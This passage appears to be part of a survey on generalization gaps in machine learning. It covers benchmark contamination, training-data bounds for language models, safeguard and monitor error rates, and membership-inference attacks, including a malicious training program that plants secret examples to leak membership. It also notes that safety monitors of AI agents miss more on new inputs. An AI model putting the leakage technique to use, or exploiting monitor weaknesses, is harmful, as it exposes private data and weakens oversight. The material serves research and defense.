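The ranking evidence has limits. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might account for a drop of about the same number of points in every model, which would leave the models' order intact. A harder test also leaves more room for improvement, so more accurate models can lose fewer points than others even when their error rates grow by a larger factor. In an earlier study by Recht and colleagues, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the error rates of several of the more accurate models tripled, while those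 of simpler ones rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to noise in the selection frequencies. With about ten workers per picture, each measured frequency was a rough estimate. Most Flickr candidates had a low true frequency because nobody had filtered them. A candidate that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely to have a true frequency below 0.75 than an ImageNet picture with the same score. Matching the scores produced a new set whose pictures were harder to recognize than ImageNet's.

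When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This supports Recht and colleagues' view that the data had changed, but it makes the classifiers look less brittle. An adaptivity gap shared by all models could account for at most a few points of the drop.

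Part of the reason may be that ImageNet has 1,000 classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that problems with many classes are less vulnerable to this kind of overfitting than problems with two.

### How test items get into training data

For language models, the larger worry is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways this happens: web crawlers download the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat its questions, fine-tuning datasets include similar questions with answers, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores.

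Benchmark contamination has been a problem since the early large language models. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated in 2020, and a 2023 audit of Llama 2 found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes contamination by exact copies, by items with the same meaning, and by items that merely come from the same distribution as the test, such as another random part of the same benchmark. The last kind is consistent with learning theory's assumption that training and test examples share a distribution. If a model trains on half of a benchmark, its score on the other half is an unbiased estimate of its risk on that benchmark, but someone who reads the score as a measure of general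 reasoning will overestimate the model. Training directly on cases like those in a safety evaluation creates the same problem, which a later section discusses.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured this effect by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. It stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence because the model started near chance there.

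They then mixed rewritten items into other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate, and scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. However, they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions in the data they searched, so the experiment shows the effect such a rate could have but doesn't show whether duplicates affected Olmo 3's MuSR score.

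### Searching the training data

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for shared strings, such as runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. These searches miss reworded items. Spiesberger and colleagues collected rewritten test items from Olmo 3's training data and ran several standard filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the items. Together, the filters removed 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 0.6% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

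To find these duplicates, they compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. They also found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed. The figures for rewritten items are lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only the closest matches. Outsiders can run this search only when the developer publishes the training data.

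Finding overlap between the training and test data also doesn't show how much the overlap raised the score. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that the same overlap can affect models differently and need not change their ranking. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that removing contaminated items barely changed its 0.6-billion-parameter model's scores on most tests.

### Testing the model instead

When the training data are secret, researchers can check whether a model recites test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four base models, which are language models that have been pretrained but not post-trained. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, then kept writing after its answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a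 typo in one problem.

The researchers then marked every recited item as wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score | Score with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

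ERNIE fell from first place to last, while the first two models lost less than 1.5 points. The adjusted score underestimates ability, because a model might have solved some of the recited items anyway. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new items and has memorized 30% of the test. It will score 72%, and marking the memorized items wrong will reduce that to 42%. Scoring only the other items would give the correct 60%, provided the memorized items are typical of the test. The method also misses items that a model has learned from but can't recite word for word.

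Rewriting familiar items can reveal some of what recitation tests miss. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 known programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are hard to interpret on their own, because a change can make a task harder even for a model that never saw the original. With 89 tasks, each score also has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

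A more specific sign came from Terminal-Bench, another set of tasks. While solving 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, according to an automatic judge. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one.

The third approach is to write new items. An early example for language models was GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems that researchers wrote in 2024 to resemble the GSM8K test. If a model did clearly worse on the new problems than on the old ones, it had probably learned from the old problems. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard.

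In May 2026, VentureBeat reported results on DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks that its developers wrote from scratch. Claude Haiku 4.5 had scored 39% on the older SWE-Bench Pro but solved none of the DeepSWE tasks. The new tasks are also larger, so contamination of the older benchmark may account for little of the difference.

*Uncheatable Eval* points out that even newly published test questions may overlap with a model's training data, because they can repeat older material.

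### What private and fresh tests can fix

*M-GATE* (2026) notes that once a model has trained on test items, researchers may be able to detect the contamination but can't undo it. Its multilingual benchmark keeps the test set private and publishes only a leaderboard and some sample items. Crawlers can't collect the private questions, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes either. Privacy also doesn't prevent adaptive reuse, because Blum and Hardt's attack needs only the scores. Organizers still have to limit how many scores they release.

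A test that is private and used only once avoids both problems, but each one is expensive and developers can't use it to guide further work. Regularly replacing the items makes contamination less likely but makes scores harder to compare across versions. The ImageNet study shows that even a careful copy can be hard enough to lower scores by about 12 points, so a lower score on this year's test may not mean that last year's score was inflated. Some benchmark developers go further and collect new items that current models get wrong. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

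Fresh items also don't help if the grading is too lenient. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from real software projects and accepts any solution that passes a set of automatic tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to half of the tasks and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions. The scores of the top five agents fell by 14.6 points on average, which is as large as many of the drops that researchers attribute to contamination. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the automatic grades with reviews by software maintainers and found that the maintainers would not have merged many of the passing solutions into their projects.

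## Can the gap be bounded from the training data alone?

For some large networks, the training data alone is enough to prove an informative upper bound on expected risk. Such a bound avoids some of the problems with test sets, which can leak into training data or become less reliable with reuse. But most of these bounds apply to a compressed or randomized version of the network, and a fresh held-out set usually gives a tighter bound.

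### Giving predictors unequal weights

Wilson's bound for predictors with short descriptions is one case of a more general method, in which each predictor h gets its own share of the allowed failure probability δ. Before seeing the data, we give each h a weight π(h). The weights add up to at most 1, and we let the bound fail for h with probability δ·π(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the training loss of h understates its risk by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ·π(h) and solving for ε gives the penalty for h:

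√((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

By the union bound, the total failure probability is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's expected risk is at most its training loss plus its own penalty. Setting every weight to 1/|H| recovers the finite-class bound. If the loss has range Δ instead of 1, the penalty is Δ times as large.

We have to choose how much weight to give each predictor before seeing the data. Otherwise we could put all the weight on whichever predictor training picked, and even one that only memorized the data would have almost no penalty.

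Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used such weights in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* for a language model that detects hate speech. Each predictor is a prompt that tells the model what to do, and its weight is the probability that a language model assigns to its wording. The table compares two prompts that an automatic search found. The bounds hold with 90% confidence and assume 160 training comments.

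| Prompt | ln(1/π) | Training error | Bound on the error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | 17.4 | 13.1% | 47% | 11.2% |
| A long question that lists race, religion and other characteristics | 83.3 | 8.7% | 95% | 14.1% |

The long prompt did better on the training comments but worse on new ones. Its bound is about twice as high because its wording is much less probable. Even the better bound is only slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

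For networks, the usual weights come from code lengths. Suppose a code fixed in advance describes each predictor h in C(h) bits, and no description is the beginning of another. The values 2^(−C(h)) then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as weights. Substituting ln(1/π(h)) = C(h)·ln 2 into the penalty gives Wilson's formula, which is a compression bound. An ordinary compressed file doesn't indicate where it ends, so researchers usually add 2·ln C(h) to C(h)·ln 2 to account for encoding its length. Anything fixed in advance adds no bits to the description, including the architecture, the random seed and the starting weights. A network with billions of weights can therefore have a short description if the changes made in training take few bits to record.

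### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution over predictors instead of a single one. The prior π is a distribution that we fix before seeing the data, and the posterior ρ is the one that training produces. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but ρ doesn't have to follow from π by Bayes' rule. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the standard theorem, which they credit to David McAllester and Andreas Maurer. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

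average of R(h) over ρ ≤ average of R̂(h) over ρ + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) when we draw h from ρ. It is zero if training left the distribution unchanged, and it grows as ρ concentrates on predictors that were improbable under π.

For example, suppose the prior spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 phishing filters, and training on 1,000 messages picks one of them. The divergence is ln 1,024, or 6.9, and with δ = 0.05 the penalty is 8.4 percentage points. If 128 of the filters fit about equally well and the posterior spreads evenly over them, the divergence falls to ln 8, or 2.1, and the penalty to 6.8 points. When the posterior puts all its probability on a single filter h, the divergence is ln(1/π(h)), and the theorem is almost the same as the weighted bound above.

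The theorem also works for real-valued weights, which no finite code can describe exactly. Take a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around the starting weights w₀ as the prior, and one with the same σ around the trained weights w as the posterior. The divergence is then

KL(ρ‖π) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

If training moves each of a million weights by 0.01, the divergence is 5,000 for σ = 0.1 and 500,000 for σ = 0.01. With 50,000 examples, the penalties are 22 and 224 percentage points. A larger σ therefore lowers the penalty, but the bound uses the training loss averaged over random noise of size σ added to every weight. The bound is low only if the network still fits its data with this noise, as networks in flat regions of the loss do.

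Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks this way. Langford and Caruana had used PAC-Bayes bounds in 2001, but for networks with only two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy searched directly for the posterior with the lowest bound, and their method worked for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. In *Deep Neural Networks*, the slides for a talk later that year, Roy and Džiugaitė (2017) explain that they concentrated on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is easy to classify. The bound applies to a network that draws its weights at random from the posterior for each prediction, not to the ordinary network with fixed weights at the centre of that distribution.

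Researchers can reduce the divergence by training on part of the data first and centering the prior on the result. The theorem still applies if they compute the bound only on the remaining examples, which did not influence the prior. Those examples serve much the same purpose as a held-out set.

### Language models: whole documents

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first bounds for pretrained language models that beat random guessing. They first had to deal with the fact that cross-entropy has no upper limit, whereas the bound needs a finite range Δ. They therefore mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over all V tokens:

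smoothed probability = (1 − α)·(model's probability) + α/V

No token then has a probability below α/V. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss on a token can't exceed 19 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats), and the loss on a well-predicted token rises by at most 0.15 bits.

They treated each whole document as one example, which made n so small that they had to compress the model drastically. They kept the network's random starting weights fixed and trained only a short list of numbers, which they expanded into changes to those weights using fixed random matrices. They then rounded these numbers to a few levels and encoded them. The table shows the results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, in bits per token. Random guessing has a loss of 15.62.

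| Model | Guaranteed upper limit | Loss on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Trained normally | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The normally trained model's bound is vacuous. The compressed model has an informative bound, but it predicts far worse and often writes ungrammatical text, so nobody would use it.

The results still help explain why language models generalize. Shuffling the order of the tokens in each training sequence loosened the bounds and made the bound on next-token errors vacuous. A bound that depends only on the size of the hypothesis class would not change when the data are shuffled. The bounds were also no worse for larger models than for smaller ones, and the bound for a model with 849 million weights was 12.01 bits.

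### Language models: single tokens

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tokenwise gap from the first section, so that every token could count as an example. For a fixed model, the difference between the expected and the actual loss on a token is zero on average, whatever tokens came before it. Over a long text, the positive and negative differences therefore largely cancel, even though the tokens depend on each other. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to such sequences, gives the same penalty as before, with n as the number of tokens.

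A training set of 1.2 trillion tokens was large enough to bound the loss of LLaMA2 models that others had already trained normally, once the weights were rounded to about 2 bits each and the predictions were smoothed. These models write good text. The upper limits were 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.51 for the 13-billion one and 6.39 for the 70-billion one, compared with 14.97 for random guessing.

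The largest model has the weakest guarantee because it takes the most bits to describe. At 2 bits per weight, its description takes about 140 billion bits, and the square root in the penalty is √(97 billion / 2.4 trillion), or 0.20. Multiplying that by the loss range of about 15 bits gives a penalty of 3 bits. For the smallest model, the same calculation gives about 1 bit. Someone who chose among the three by their guarantees would pick the smallest, although the larger models predicted the training text better.

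Finzi and colleagues tightened the penalty by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. If the loss varies little, the penalty is roughly proportional to the description length per token instead of its square root. In their example, a typical model with 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a description length of about 1/9 nat per training token.

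| Part of the penalty | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Description length per token × loss of random guessing (1/9 × 11) | 1.2 |
| Smoothing the predictions | 0.5 |
| Rounding the weights | 0.1 |
| Variation of the loss | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The model's training loss is about 2 nats, so its loss on new data is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats, well below the 11 nats of random guessing. But the penalty added to the training loss is nearly as large as that loss, while the measured gap of such models is close to zero. A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct token, compared with 14% at the training loss.

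Finzi and colleagues also computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The bound improved as the models grew, when the training data increased in proportion to the number of weights. Larger models had less variation in their loss and degraded less when the researchers rounded their weights to 4 bits. But the largest part of the penalty didn't shrink, because it depends on the ratio of weights to tokens, which the researchers held constant.

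Finzi and colleagues therefore tried another way to measure how much information a model contains. Imagine a sender who transmits the training text to a receiver while both train identical copies of the model on it as it arrives. Each passage takes as many bits as the current model's loss on it. The transmission would have been shorter if both had started with the finished model, and the difference is an estimate of how much the model learned from the text. This quantity grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so it shrinks relative to the amount of training text. At the sizes they measured, the resulting bounds were looser than those from rounding but improved faster. By extrapolation, this description would become shorter than the rounded one at around 20 to 30 billion weights. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why models absorb so little information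 per token.

Both token-level bounds limit only the tokenwise gap, so they don't cover new contexts. A model that predicted well after every context in its training text and wrote gibberish after any other would have a small tokenwise gap. It would probably need a very long description, because it would have to recognize the training contexts, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues reply that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens just by memorizing. They also found a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of the tokenwise risk and the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. This evidence is weak, because it comes from a few models of one family, which improve on most measures as they get larger.

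### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Zhu and colleagues extended compression bounds to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. As the first section described, the gap in reward for these models comes partly from the choice of prompts and partly from sampling only a few answers to each. Sampling the answers complicates the proof, because a union bound over many possible models is simplest when each model's reward is a fixed function of the same random data, but here each model samples its answers from its own distribution.

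The solution is to draw the randomness in advance. We draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution for every combination of prompt, position in the answer and token in the vocabulary. At each position, the model adds these numbers to its scores for the tokens and outputs the token with the highest total. Suppose it gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.8. The totals are then 2.3 and 2.8, so it outputs "no". Over many draws it outputs "yes" 73% of the time, exactly as in ordinary sampling. The answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply as before.

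Let n be the number of training prompts, k the number of answers per prompt and C the number of bits needed to describe what training changed in the model. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward on new prompts is at least the average training reward minus

(1 + 1/√k) · √((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

The 1 in the first bracket accounts for the choice of prompts, and the 1/√k accounts for the sampling of answers. With 10,000 prompts, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit update has a penalty of 7.2 percentage points. For a million-bit update the penalty is 662 points, which makes the bound vacuous because the reward can't vary by more than 100 points. Reducing this penalty to 7.2 points would take about 84 million prompts.

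A normal fine-tuning update is far too large for this, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models in three steps.

1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, starting from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B and using an ordinary, fairly large update.
2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token. The student's update consisted of only 3,984 numbers, which fixed matrices turned into changes throughout the network.
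3. They rounded each number to one of five levels and compressed the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte.

The bound depends on the final update and its reward, regardless of how training found that update, so a larger teacher does not loosen the bound. Training the tiny update directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average.

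They tested the method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. For mathematics, with 456,285 problems and a 7,726-bit update, the formula gives 7.7 points for the choice of prompts and 1.0 for the sampling of answers. Another 2.2 points come from measuring the training reward on a random sample of 4,096 problems instead of all of them.

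The guarantee applies only to the student, which kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. It requires that the base model did not depend on the prompts, some of which come from public collections such as MMLU. If Qwen's developers trained the base model on those questions, the model would contain information about the sample that the bit count leaves out, and the guarantee would no longer follow.

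### Certifying an unmodified network

All the bounds so far certify a network that somebody has randomized, rounded or smoothed. Bazinet and colleagues certify the original network f by comparing it with a simpler surrogate g. Whenever f is wrong and g is right, the two disagree, so

R(f) ≤ R(g) + (probability that f and g disagree)

The surrogate is simple enough to have a good bound of its own. One can estimate the disagreement rate without labels, using examples from P that had no influence on either network, and add a margin from the binomial distribution. The bound on the surrogate's risk covers any mistakes that both networks make, which the earlier method of comparing two copies of a network would miss.

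The table shows the resulting 99% confidence limits on the error of two ordinary image classifiers. The surrogates in the first, fourth and fifth rows depend on only part of the training sample, so the remaining examples help test them.

| How they built and certified the surrogate | Limit on CIFAR-10 error | Limit on MNIST error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random part of the sample, tested on the rest | 17.4% | 1.8% |
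| PAC-Bayes | 28.1% | 4.8% |
| Compression | 35.1% | 3.5% |
| Training examples added only as needed | 57.1% | 3.9% |
| Best of several methods for selecting informative examples | 81.7% | 21.5% |
| For comparison: measured test error of the original network | 5.8% | 0.5% |

Earlier methods that leave the network unchanged gave much looser limits. One gave a limit of 90.6% for CIFAR-10, slightly above the 90% error rate expected from random guessing. Another, based on the norms of the weights, gave about 10²¹%.

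The certificates are loose partly because the original network is better than its surrogate. When f is right and g is wrong, the inequality still adds their disagreement to the bound on f's error. In the PAC-Bayes case for CIFAR-10, the surrogate's test error was 11.3% and the original's was 5.8%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 5.5% of pictures, so the certificate could not fall below about 11.3 + 5.5 = 16.8%, even with unlimited data.

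The tightest certificates also rely heavily on examples the surrogate did not train on. The surrogate in the first row has an ordinary test-set bound. The PAC-Bayes surrogate used a network trained on 60 or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training sample as its prior, and the posterior stayed very close to that prior, with a divergence of only 1.6.

The same inequality can bound the difference in error between a rounded model and its original. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of two language models that classify product reviews. Using 4 bits per weight and the better rounding method for each model, they guaranteed that the error changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. A developer who has a bound only for the rounded model could use this guarantee to extend the bound to the original.

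### Comparison with a held-out set

If the examples had no influence on the model, the bound does not have to account for the model's description. Zhu and colleagues prove this for their own setting, where the terms containing C drop out. With 4,096 new prompts and 64 answers to each, the remaining penalty would be 2.4 percentage points, compared with 10.9 for the mathematics student. The guarantee would also hold for the teacher, or for any other model that had not trained on those prompts.

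Each training run consisted of 200 updates with 64 prompts each, so it used at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics problems. The rest could have served as a held-out set.

The comparison is similar for the image classifiers. Bazinet and colleagues measured disagreement on about 9,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. If they had used those pictures' labels and found the same 5.8% error, the binomial bound would have been about 6.5%, compared with 17.4% for their best certificate. Their method is useful mainly when unlabeled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive.

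A bound from training data holds for every candidate model at once, so developers can use it to choose among them. Zhu and colleagues tried ten different numbers of rounding levels and kept the one with the best bound. Recording their choice added only 4 bits to the description. Held-out scores, by contrast, become biased when developers use them for many such choices. A training-data bound also lets developers train on every example they have, although the image classifiers show that the tighter versions often lose this advantage.

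The other benefit of a compression bound is that it helps explain why a model generalizes. A held-out score shows that the model generalizes, while a compression bound connects this to the fact that a short description fits a large amount of data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, accept a looser bound for this reason. They approximate the internal activity of GPT-2 and Gemma-2B with a limited set of features, and their penalty grows with the number of features in use instead of the number of weights. They concede that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound, because they keep the models fixed and use new text, but it would not connect generalization to the models' internal structure.

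### Which model and which data

Anyone who relies on one of these guarantees needs to check which model it covers and which data must be a fair sample from P.

| Source of the bound | Model it certifies | What must be a fair sample from P |
|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Network that redraws its weights for each prediction | Training pictures, i.i.d. |
| Lotfi and colleagues, documents | Severely compressed and smoothed GPT-2 | Documents, i.i.d. |
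| Lotfi and colleagues, tokens | Rounded and smoothed LLaMA2 | Next tokens after the contexts in the text; they may depend on each other |
| Finzi and colleagues | Rounded and smoothed Pythia | The same |
| Zhu and colleagues | Student with a tiny, rounded update | Prompts, i.i.d. |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Original network | Labeled and unlabeled examples, i.i.d. |
| Held-out set | Any model that the set did not influence | Held-out examples, i.i.d. |

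The i.i.d. assumption can fail even in very large datasets. Zhu and colleagues' tightest guarantee is for database queries, where they count 2,544,390 training questions as independent, although these cover only 16,583 databases, or about 153 questions each. The assumption is reasonable if P means further questions about the same databases, but a company that uses the model on its own database needs a guarantee for new ones. In the worst case, where the model gets either all or none of the questions on a database right, only the 16,583 databases count as independent examples. The part of the penalty due to the choice of prompts would then rise from 3.3 to 41 percentage points.

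## What harm does a large gap do by itself?

A large gap can do harm even if every new input comes from P. Safeguards fail more often on new inputs than on their training data, and outsiders may be able to tell whose data a model was trained on. A model trained to get high scores from a learned judge can also learn to produce the answers that the judge most overrates.

### Safeguards that look better than they are

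Suppose a company trains a classifier to detect dangerous requests to its chatbot, such as those for help making a weapon. The classifier misses 1% of the dangerous requests in its training sample and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On new requests from the same source, it misses 8% and wrongly flags 1%. The table assumes a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Per day | Expected from training scores | Actual |
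|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests missed | 1 | 8 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of flagged requests that are dangerous | 9% | 0.9% |

The staff who review flagged requests have about nine times as much work as the company planned for. If they cope by making the classifier less sensitive, it will miss even more dangerous requests.

The overestimate grows when the company combines safeguards. Suppose the chatbot itself refuses 99% of the dangerous requests it trained on and 92% of new ones, and the two safeguards fail independently. From the training scores, the company would expect one dangerous request in 10,000 to get past both, but 64 in 10,000 new ones would. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions for misconduct.

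Scoring the safeguards on held-out requests corrects the estimate but doesn't shrink the gap. The main difficulty is labeling. Measuring a miss rate of 8% to within 2 percentage points takes about 700 dangerous requests, and a company that sampled traffic at random would have to label seven million requests to find them. Staff can write dangerous requests instead, but these may not resemble real ones. More training data would shrink the gap but needs the same scarce labels. Stronger regularization needs no labels but can raise the error on unusual requests.

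### Telling who was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training sample. This can reveal private information. For example, if a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who finds out that someone's record was in the sample learns that the person has that disease.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the attack as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives an example from the training sample S or a new one from P. The attacker may query the model and then guesses where the example came from. The attacker's advantage is the share of new examples the attacker calls "new" minus the share of training examples the attacker calls "new". It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

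Suppose the loss can't exceed some number B, and the attacker answers "new" with probability ℓ/B, where ℓ is the model's loss on the example. Averaged over training samples, the advantage is then

E[loss on a new example]/B − E[loss on a training example]/B = E[gap]/B

With the 0-1 loss, B is 1 and the advantage equals the expected gap. The attacker answers "new" whenever the model is wrong. For the mail filter with 2% training error and 8% expected risk, the advantage is 6 percentage points, so the attacker is right 53% of the time. For the pure memorizer, the advantage is 50 points.

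An attacker who sees the model's probabilities may do better. The second filter from the first section had no gap in 0-1 loss, but it was far more confident in its errors on new messages, so an attacker could identify 5% of those messages as new. Yeom and colleagues also tested an attack on image classifiers that compared each picture's loss with the average training loss. It recognized over 99% of the training pictures. When half the pictures were new, its "training" labels were correct 50.5% of the time for handwritten digits, 69.4% for CIFAR-10 and 87.4% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

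A model with a small gap can still leak which examples it was trained on. Yeom and colleagues wrote a malicious training program that added secret extra examples, which let an accomplice check whether a given picture was in the training sample. The accomplice's advantage was at least 0.98 for large enough networks, even on handwritten digits, where the gap was under 2 points. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points on every dataset.

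### Why an average doesn't protect unusual people

Even with honest training, the gap can be small on average but large for a few people. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic network is equally accurate for 99% of patients whether or not it trained on their records. The other 1% have unusual symptoms, and the network is always right about them if it trained on their records but right only half the time if it didn't. The average gap is 0.5 points, but the simple attack has an advantage of 50 points on the unusual patients.

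Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines a score for this effect. The memorization of example i is

mem(i) = P(correct on xᵢ after training on S) − P(correct on xᵢ after training on S without example i)

The unusual patients have a score of ½ and the others a score of 0. The average memorization score, taken over the examples and over possible samples, equals the expected gap, apart from a usually negligible difference from training on n − 1 examples instead of n. This is the stability identity from the second section, with an example removed instead of replaced. A large gap in 0-1 loss therefore means that the model has memorized many labels.

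Feldman argues that a model may need to memorize some training labels to reach low error on new data. Real data contain many small subpopulations, such as a bird species photographed from an odd angle, and a sample of n examples will include some of them only once. Memorizing the label of that single example helps with future cases if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the distribution, but is almost useless if the subpopulation is much rarer. One example isn't enough to tell which case applies, so a learner must also memorize the useless outliers to get the benefit of memorizing the useful examples.

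Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and a sample of 50,000 examples in ten classes. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's error of about 15%.

The argument assumes that the label of a rare example is hard to infer from the rest of the data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument, suggesting that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

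### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits memorization. A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one training example changes the probability of any set of resulting models by at most a factor of e^ε. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. Yeom and colleagues prove that no membership attack on a model trained this way can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. Since the simple attack's advantage equals the expected gap in 0-1 loss, that gap can't exceed e^ε − 1 either. For ε = 0.05, the limit is 5.1 percentage points. For ε above 0.69, the limit is more than 1 and rules nothing out, because the gap can never exceed 1.

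Unlike a small average gap, differential privacy covers every individual, because its definition applies to every example in every possible sample. The protection is weaker for people who contributed several examples. For someone with ten messages in the sample, ε is effectively ten times as large.

Limiting memorization lowers accuracy. In 2017 results that Feldman cites, training with privacy protection lowered a network's accuracy on photographed house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Better methods can recover some of this loss, but Feldman's argument implies that part of it is unavoidable when rare examples matter. The loss also differs between groups. In one of Feldman's calculations, one group supplies 50,000 examples and another 10,000, and each consists of 5,000 subpopulations. Capping every memorization score at ½ adds about 1.5 percentage points to the larger group's error and 3.5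 to the smaller group's. Regularization and model compression can have the same effect because they also limit memorization.

### What large language models memorize

Language models trained on each text once have almost no gap in next-token loss, but membership inference can work on them to some extent. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to compare the loss on a text when it was in the training data with the loss when it was not. They measured success by the probability that a random training text gets a higher membership score than a random new one. Guessing would give 0.5.

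Models with 10 million to a billion weights scored between 0.55 and 0.70 after one pass over a standard amount of data. Repeating the data raised the score. A 44-million-weight model scored 0.62 after one pass over its full dataset and 0.74 after two passes over half of it. Longer texts, texts with unusual words and texts seen late in training tended to be easier to identify.

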